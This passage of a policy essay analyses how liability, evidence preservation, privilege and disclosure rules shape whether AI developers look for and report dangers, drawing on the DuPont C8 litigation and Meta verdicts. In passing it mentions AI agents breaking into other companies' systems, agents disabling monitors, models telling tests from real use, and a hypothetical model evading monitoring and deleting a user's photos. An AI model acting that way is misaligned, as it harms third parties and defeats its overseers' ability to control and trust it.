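So far, the largest preservation order against an AI developer has covered its users' conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted evidence that people used ChatGPT to read its articles. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. The newspaper argued that users who had got round its paywall were the most likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Wang, the same magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

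OpenAI appealed and called the order a breach of its promises to users. The order exempted ChatGPT's business and university versions but covered hundreds of millions of users who had no connection to the newspaper. It preserved chats about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble that users had deleted. At least one user tried to intervene in the case, and Wang refused. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. It stopped applying to new chats on 26 September, after four and a half months.

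The second dispute was about how many logs the newspapers could read. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million conversations, then proposed to search them itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample under a protective order, with identifying details removed, and Stein agreed in January 2026. Removing names doesn't fully protect people who describe their own lives in detail. But if OpenAI had chosen which logs were relevant, the newspapers would have had no way to check its choices.

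The same conflict arises in safety cases, with higher stakes on both sides. Families who blame a chatbot for a death need the conversation, and a user who deletes it destroys the evidence. Keeping every chat for everybody is a poor answer, because it exposes the many to help the few, and European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Some companies already keep less than that. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed it to retain conversations that its safety systems flag for up to two years, while it deletes most others much sooner. A legal duty could follow that pattern and require developers to keep flagged conversations and the staff review of them. (OpenAI's review of Jesse Van Rootselaar's account would have been such a record.)

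Tests and internal agents pose much less of a privacy problem because the "user" is usually the company itself. This makes SB 53's omission of test transcripts harder to defend.

### A shield for candid analysis

Keeping more records gives plaintiffs more to find. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves, and expect their lawyers to push for less candour. They add that the companies would probably respond that their frequent warnings show how seriously they took the danger. A legislature could remove the fear of creating such evidence by keeping candid safety analysis out of court, as has been done in aviation and medicine.

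Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes their names, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish them, except when a report involves an accident or a crime. After an air crash, lawyers in a damages suit can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Hospitals have had broader protection since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. If a hospital analyses an error and sends the analysis to an approved safety organisation, the analysis is privileged, but the patient's medical record is not.

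It is not clear how much of the reporting is due to the protection. In 2012, federal inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only about 14 percent of the events that harmed patients, mostly because they did not think of the rest as reportable. Privilege does not fix that. Without any shield, AI developers have also disclosed that their agents broke into other companies' systems, although some had little choice. But Purdy's letter is direct evidence that fear of legal discovery can stop scientists from writing to each other, which a shield is meant to prevent.

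A shield like the one hospitals have would probably have changed the PFAS cases a great deal. Plaintiffs could still have obtained raw measurements, such as the cord blood results and the readings from people's taps. They would not have had Purdy's risk assessment, the memo about the "myth" of biodegradability or the drafts in which Harold Hodge warned 3M of a possible serious problem. Without those documents, they could have proved what was in the water but not that the companies understood what it meant, which punitive damages depend on. A company might also try to shield its measurements by having the protected safety programme collect them.

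A Florida hospital argued that the 2005 act let it withhold reports of medical errors, but in 2017 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the act did not protect records that Florida law already required the hospital to keep. A shield is therefore safer if the law first lists the records the shield doesn't cover. SB 53 lists almost none, so adding a shield to it now would let a company hide its analysis and still delete the data.

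American environmental law offers another model. Oregon in 1993, and then around 20 other states, made companies' internal environmental audits privileged. The EPA opposed these laws. It preferred to reduce fines for companies that found their own violations, reported them promptly and fixed them, without making the audits privileged. The EPA's approach rewards companies for disclosing violations to the regulator, but it doesn't protect them from private lawsuits, which can cost far more than a fine.

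If legislators want to shield AI developers' risk analyses, they could make the shield depend on disclosure. A developer that sent its analysis to the regulator within, say, 30 days could keep that document out of damages suits, though not the test data behind it. Anything the developer withheld from the regulator would have no protection. Under that rule, 3M could have shielded Hodge's warning only by sending it to the EPA.

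## Liability rules and the incentive to find out

In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 exposure further, but executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued" (Shapira and Zingales, 2026, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*). Legal protection for candid analysis would not have helped, because the company had chosen not to gather the evidence to analyse. Whether a company does such a study depends partly on who pays for harm, when they pay, and whether they pay more if they knew about it.

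### Why concealment can pay

A company that hides a danger pays for the harm only if somebody traces it to the company's product and wins a claim, usually years later. Its expected cost today is the harm times the chance that it will have to pay, discounted for what it can earn on the money in the meantime.

Suppose a company's product does $1 billion of harm and there is a 50 percent chance that anyone traces the harm to the company. The expected bill is $500 million. If the company earns 8 percent a year on its money, a bill due in 20 years costs it $500 million ÷ 1.08²⁰ today, or about $107 million. A bill due in 3 years costs it about $397 million. Spending $200 million to prevent the harm would therefore save the company money if it expected to pay in 3 years, but not if it expected to pay in 20.

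Hiding evidence can both reduce the chance that harm is traced to a company and delay the payment if it is. Halving the chance halves the expected bill, while moving the payment from year 3 to year 20 cuts its present value by nearly three-quarters. A company can therefore profit from keeping a finding secret even if it is sure the secret will come out eventually.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

Shapira, a law professor, and Zingales, a finance professor, did this calculation for a real decision. They used trial transcripts, interviews and internal documents disclosed in lawsuits, and searched press coverage for the names of the people involved.

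In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected tap water near the Washington Works and found C8 in it. That May the heads of nine business units met the company's scientists and lawyers to discuss what to do. They could stop using C8, keep using it but cut emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and DuPont more than doubled production.

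According to a memo about the meeting, cutting emissions would cost $1 million for an incinerator and $1 million a year to run it. Shapira and Zingales converted these and the other sums into 1984 dollars.

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from making Teflon with C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Harm to the neighbours' health | $369 million |
| What DuPont eventually paid, 1997–2017 (about $1.1 billion) | About $100 million |
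| Incinerator | $18.8 million |

The incinerator would have benefited society by much more than it cost. DuPont, however, would have spent $18.8 million to avoid a possible loss worth $100 million in 1984, which made sense only if the chance of being caught was above about 19 percent. If every payment had come ten years earlier, the loss would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have paid for itself at a 7.4 percent chance.

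The settlements were worth little in 1984 terms mainly because they came so much later. At the 9.8 percent interest rate that Shapira and Zingales used, the $670 million settlement of 2017 was worth about $31 million in 1984. The 2005 settlements, though smaller, were worth roughly twice as much.

Some of the inputs are doubtful. Shapira and Zingales call their health estimate ultraconservative, but it includes 21 extra kidney cancers a year among 70,000 people, or about 600 by 2013. The Science Panel's researchers found only 105 kidney cancers in total among the 32,254 adults they followed. Still, even a tenth of the estimated harm would be about twice the cost of the incinerator. That cost seems to assume that DuPont would run the incinerator forever. If DuPont had stopped in 2013, when it gave up C8, the cost would have been about $15 million and the threshold about 15 percent.

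It is harder to tell whether executives in 1984 would have put their chance of being caught below 19 percent. Shapira and Zingales think so, because the neighbours' success depended on several unlikely events. Bilott was a corporate defence lawyer who knew how to read the files. DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had only just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, and the neighbours' lawyers spent settlement money on blood tests. If each event had a 50 percent chance, all four would happen about 6 percent of the time. But almost any chain of events looks improbable afterwards, and DuPont could have been exposed another way, such as through 3M's reports to the EPA. Shapira and Zingales have stronger evidence from 1991, when the EPA offered reduced penalties and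 companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years together. This suggests that most companies that kept quiet in 1984 were getting away with it.

The study shows that polluting could have been profitable, but not that the executives made that calculation. The meeting memo, which Shapira and Zingales have put online, recorded a consensus that C8 posed no health hazard at low, long-term exposure. Shapira and Zingales cite a description of C8 as the company's "number one legal issue" as a sign that managers expected a large bill, but they date it to the 1980s in one place and the early 1990s in another. They accept that the documents reflect real uncertainty about the harm.

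The people who made the decision had little to fear personally. By 2003, when the press began to pay attention, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. In the press coverage searched, the only executive from that period named in connection with C8 was Bruce Karrh, the chief medical officer, whose department had wanted to stop.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

DuPont at least had water samples to discuss. A company can also avoid finding out, and some liability rules make that the cheapest choice.

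Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 100. A test that costs 5 shows whether the product is dangerous, and a fix costs 30. Testing the product and fixing it if necessary has an expected cost of 11 (5 plus 20 percent of 30) and avoids expected harm of 20, so the test is worth running for society. The table shows what the company pays under different rules.

| Rule | Don't test | Test, and fix if dangerous |
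|---|---|---|
| Liability only for dangers the company knew about | 0 | 11 |
| Strict liability, harm always traced | 20 | 11 |
| Strict liability, harm traced half the time | 10 | 11 |

If the company is liable only for known dangers, it pays nothing for those it hasn't discovered. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it was at fault, so it has a reason to test, but only if it thinks the chance of the harm being traced to it is above 55 percent (11 ÷ 20). Between 30 and 55 percent, it would fix a danger it happened to learn of but wouldn't pay to test for one. Below 30 percent, it wouldn't fix even a known danger. Delay has the same effect as a low chance of being traced. At an 8 percent discount rate, a bill of 20 due in eight years is worth 10.8 today, which is less than 11, so the company wouldn't test even if it were certain to be caught.

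American courts generally hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, so ignorance is not an outright excuse. But a plaintiff still has to prove general causation, which requires that someone has done the research. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that this requirement rewards ignorance in practice. A manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability, because nobody else is likely to do it either, while one that investigates may produce the proof plaintiffs need. She reported that more than 80 percent of chemicals on the market had no toxicity research.

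Wagner separates uncertainty that science cannot remove from uncertainty that a company could have removed by testing. For example, proving that a dose causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, and no court could expect a company to do that. A company could run a basic animal study, but courts have put the burden of both kinds of uncertainty on the plaintiff. The distinction is useful for AI. Nobody yet has a reliable test of how a model behaves when it is sure that no one is watching, but a developer can count how often its agents disabled a monitor last month.

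Her account does not hold for every company. By 1992 DuPont had 1,380 studies to list in the EPA's audit, and 3M had tested its workers' blood for years. Companies also test to protect staff, satisfy customers and make the product work. The theory is better at explaining which studies they don't do, such as the surfactant tests that 3M's division refused to fund.

Disclosure duties can discourage testing too. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a mathematical model to compare two rules for companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, companies publish good results and hide bad ones. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of silence, because a silent company may not have tested. If disclosure is compulsory, consumers learn more from each test, but companies run fewer tests because they will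 lose sales if the result is bad. Either rule can be better for society, depending on how much testing the duty discourages.

The result is the same if companies are liable only for carelessness. Under strict liability, the choice of disclosure rule does not matter, because consumers know they will be fully compensated and the price already includes the risk. This holds only if the victims are customers and are always compensated. DuPont's neighbours had not bought Teflon, and many of them could not have been compensated for illnesses that nobody had linked to C8. Polinsky and Shavell point out that compulsory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, so their model supports combining disclosure with a duty to test.

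Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) describes a similar problem when companies police their own staff. Monitoring prevents some wrongdoing but also uncovers wrongdoing that the company then has to pay for. An AI developer that monitors its agents has the same problem. Suppose its agents cause ten incidents a year, each doing $100 of harm, and the company pays only for the two that outsiders trace to it. Better monitoring would prevent three incidents, but its logs would make the other seven traceable. The total harm would fall from $1,000 to $700, while the company's bill would rise from $200 to $700.

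Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, proposed to solve this with high penalties that are reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report. In the example, a court could charge an unmonitored company 500 for each traced incident, which is the harm of 100 divided by the 20 percent chance of tracing it, for a total of 1,000. A company that monitored and reported would pay 100 for each incident, or 700 in total. A company would therefore be willing to spend up to 300 on monitoring, which equals the harm that monitoring prevents.

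### Does candour count against AI developers?

VandeHei and Allen warn that candour can hurt AI companies in court because product liability "turns on two words: *foreseeable* and *knew*". Plaintiffs have many opportunities to use the companies' words against them. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone, and that courts had refused to give chatbots the legal immunity that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

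A chief executive's public statement that AI could escape human control helps a plaintiff argue that an escape was foreseeable. But outside researchers have published the same warning many times, so a court that holds developers to an expert's knowledge would probably find an escape foreseeable even without the statement. A company therefore gains little by staying silent about a risk that is already widely known.

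A specific internal result is far more damaging, because it can show that the company knew what this model did and released it anyway. Keeping the result secret protects the company until someone finds it, and then makes the case against the company worse. Publishing it can help the defence, since it makes the company harder to accuse of failing to warn people. The foam makers' claim to immunity as government contractors depended on such a warning. Disclosure is less useful against claims from those who never chose the product, such as a company whose systems a developer's agent breaks into.

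Social media offers the nearest test of how companies react. PBS reported that on 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children. The jury counted thousands of violations, and the penalties came to $375 million. Jurors had read Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from former employees turned whistleblowers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that they found Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Meta's lawyers said the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful content, but that some of it gets through.

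The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had been hooked on their services as a child (ABA Journal (2026)). Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google, YouTube's owner, said YouTube is not a social media site, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

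There is no clear public evidence that either verdict has led Meta or Google to do more or less internal research, though a reduction would be hard to see from outside. The best evidence that litigation affects research is the lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers that came out in the District of Columbia's case. The lawyers gave that advice years before any jury ruled, which suggests the prospect of lawsuits can change research without a verdict.

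The New Mexico penalty was also small for a company of Meta's size. Newsday reported that Meta had $201 billion in sales the previous year, so $375 million was about 16 hours of sales. The $17.1 billion Meta later agreed to pay 29 states was about a month of sales, which is more likely to change what its lawyers advise.

New Mexico won by showing a gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public. A company can avoid that gap by publishing its research or by not doing any. A verdict of this kind treats both the same, so it isn't obvious which one a company's advisers would recommend.

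### What each rule would do

The following rules are the main candidates for making AI developers look for dangers and disclose them. They can be combined.

| Rule | Testing | Recording | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | More, if the company expects others to trace the harm soon | Less, because records help others to trace it | Little direct effect |
| Penalties that grow with delay | More only if the count starts before the company knows | Less, because records show when it knew | Faster at first, harder after a long silence |
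| Lower penalties for prompt reports | More, because a bad result costs less | More, because the company must prove it was prompt | More, if the penalty for silence is high enough |
| Duty to test | More, but mostly the required tests | More, because the company must prove it tested | None, unless it must also file the results |
| Presumption against a party that withholds evidence | Little effect | Less reason to hide records, no reason to create them | Only after someone sues |

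### Strict liability

Strict liability removes the benefit of ignorance, because the company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew. No American state has adopted it for frontier AI models in general, though injured users can already argue that a chatbot is a defective product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would give people a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. The bill will also lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

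Liability has a serious weakness where AI could cause a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. In the testing example, a company worth only 50 could lose no more than 50. Its expected loss from not testing would be 20 percent of that, or 10, so it would skip the test even if the harm were certain to be traced. Frontier developers are very large, but a catastrophe could still cost more than they are worth.

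Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has suggested that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court could add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen. The developer would then pay for the risk while it was still able to. The amount would be hard to set, because a jury would have to estimate how close a minor break-in came to something much worse, and experts' estimates of that differ by large factors.

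Strict liability also depends on others tracing the harm, which secret settlements make harder. Shapira and Zingales argue that a plaintiff who agrees to secrecy in return for a larger payment keeps the whole gain, while other victims bear the loss. They propose taxing settlements that include confidentiality clauses, with exemptions for people who have real privacy interests.

### Penalties that grow with delay

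Interest is the simplest penalty of this kind. American courts can add prejudgment interest, which compensates a plaintiff for the time between the injury and the judgment. If a company earned 8 percent a year while it waited, compound interest at 8 percent would cancel the benefit of waiting. In the $1 billion example, the bill after 20 years would be $4.66 billion, and the expected cost today would rise from $107 million back to $500 million.

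Courts usually award simple interest, calculated only on the original sum, which would make the bill $2.6 billion and the expected cost about $279 million. Many states cap the rate, and Shapira and Zingales report that the law in the DuPont trials made interest almost impossible to win. They propose making interest easier to win and tying the rate to the company's own cost of borrowing.

The date from which interest or a penalty starts to accrue matters more than the rate. A company owes the same interest from the date of an injury whether or not it knew of the danger, but a company that never learned of the danger avoids any penalty that runs from the day of discovery, like the one the EPA calculated for DuPont's cord blood result.

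Growing penalties can also discourage a company from reporting a finding late. At the old rate of $25,000 a day, the possible fine for an unreported finding would have reached about $91 million after ten years. If an employee came across it then, reporting it would expose the company to that fine, and managers might reasonably hope that the finding would stay lost. Shapira and Zingales make the related point that severe sanctions in general give companies more reason to avoid detection. A growing penalty therefore works best with a cheap way to confess, like the one the EPA offered chemical companies in 1991.

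### Lower penalties for prompt reports

A company that has found a danger will report it if reporting costs less than the penalty for silence times the chance of being caught. If the harm and the penalty for silence are both 100 and the chance of being caught is 10 percent, a silent company can expect to pay 10. The penalty for reporting then has to be below 10, so a company that reports pays less than a tenth of the harm it did. To charge companies that report the full 100, the government would have to threaten silent ones with more than 1,000. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so damages in private lawsuits may not be able to go that high, though a statute could set civil fines by a different formula.

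American antitrust enforcers have had success with sparing the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses. Every member therefore worries that another will confess first. A developer with a worrying test result usually has no partner who might confess, which makes silence safer. Employees who could go to a regulator are the closest substitute for such a partner, so protecting them would make leniency work better.

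Under an early version of California's SB 813, developers could have had their models certified by approved private bodies and used the certificates as a defence in injury lawsuits. That would have given developers a strong reason to submit to outside testing. It would also have shifted the losses from a poor certifier's mistakes onto the people injured, and certifiers have a reason to be lenient when developers can choose and pay them.

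### A duty to test

A duty to test addresses ignorance directly. But if the company pays only for dangers it knows about, the fine for skipping the test must exceed the cost of the test plus the expected cost of fixing what it finds. In the example, the test costs 5 and brings a 20 percent chance of having to spend 30 on a fix, which adds an expected cost of 6. The fine must therefore exceed 11, or the company would do better to pay it and stay ignorant.

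SB 53 comes close to such a duty by requiring large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. But developers write those plans themselves and can leave out tests they would rather not run.

Courts can also order research after the fact, which legal scholars call a knowledge remedy. The best example is the study of DuPont's neighbours, which followed from their medical monitoring claim. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2023) goes further and proposes a legal claim for deliberate ignorance itself. A court could also presume that an untested product causes the harm that the missing test would have looked for, and require the company to prove otherwise. These remedies apply only after somebody has been exposed, so they suit chatbots better than a model that might help to build a weapon.

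Written test requirements go out of date. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. An AI test can become obsolete within months, yet a company that has passed it may still claim to have done everything required. Newer models can also often distinguish tests from real use, so passing may be weaker evidence of how they behave in use. A regulator could set the questions and let outside evaluators choose the methods and update them as models change. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for such evaluators, so that a developer could not sue them for probing its models.

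### A presumption against the party that withholds evidence

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to products marketed from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless or knew of the danger. Defect and causation are difficult to prove without the company's records.

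Article 9 lets a court order the company to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in a form people can understand, rather than deliver a room full of unsorted boxes, as DuPont did to Bilott.

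Under Article 10, if the company refuses disclosure, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

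If the imaginary developer eventually sold its model in Europe, the model might evade a customer's monitoring and delete the family photographs of someone who used the customer's service. That person could ask for the March 2027 test, in which the model evaded monitoring in 2 percent of runs. If the developer refused to produce it, the court would presume a defect unless the developer proved otherwise. A company with a mildly bad result would often do better to hand it over.

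But Article 9 covers only evidence that the company has at its disposal, so a developer that never ran the test has nothing to disclose. The same may be true of one that deleted the transcripts the day after the test, unless a national court treats the deletion as a refusal to disclose. The rule therefore makes reassuring evidence more valuable but doesn't make anyone look for worrying evidence. The claimant also has to show first that the claim is plausible, which requires somebody to suspect the product.

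The directive leaves large gaps for AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the July attack. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It would not have helped DuPont's neighbours either, because they were harmed by factory waste rather than a product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability law for fault-based claims, with similar rules on evidence, but withdrew it in 2025.

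An American judge planned to use a similar presumption against DuPont. The company and West Virginia's regulators had agreed to set up a team to assess C8, and the team raised the acceptable level in water from DuPont's own guideline of 1 part per billion to 150. Bilott then learned that the team's leader and DuPont's chief C8 toxicologist had destroyed their notes. The judge ordered a search of the leader's computer, which recovered files showing that she had originally thought the level should be 1. He also ruled that he would tell jurors to draw inferences against DuPont from the toxicologist's missing papers, but the company settled before the trial. Shapira and Zingales think these rulings were a major reason for the settlement.

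Company law can help even when a company has kept no records of a risk. Directors of companies registered in Delaware, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks that matter most to the business. Delaware's courts have allowed shareholders to cite the absence of board records as a sign that directors never discussed such a risk. Shapira and Zingales say the rulings led law firms to advise boards to put safety on the agenda and document the discussion. But directors owe this duty to shareholders, who may have profited from the company's silence, and in 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to obtain internal documents.
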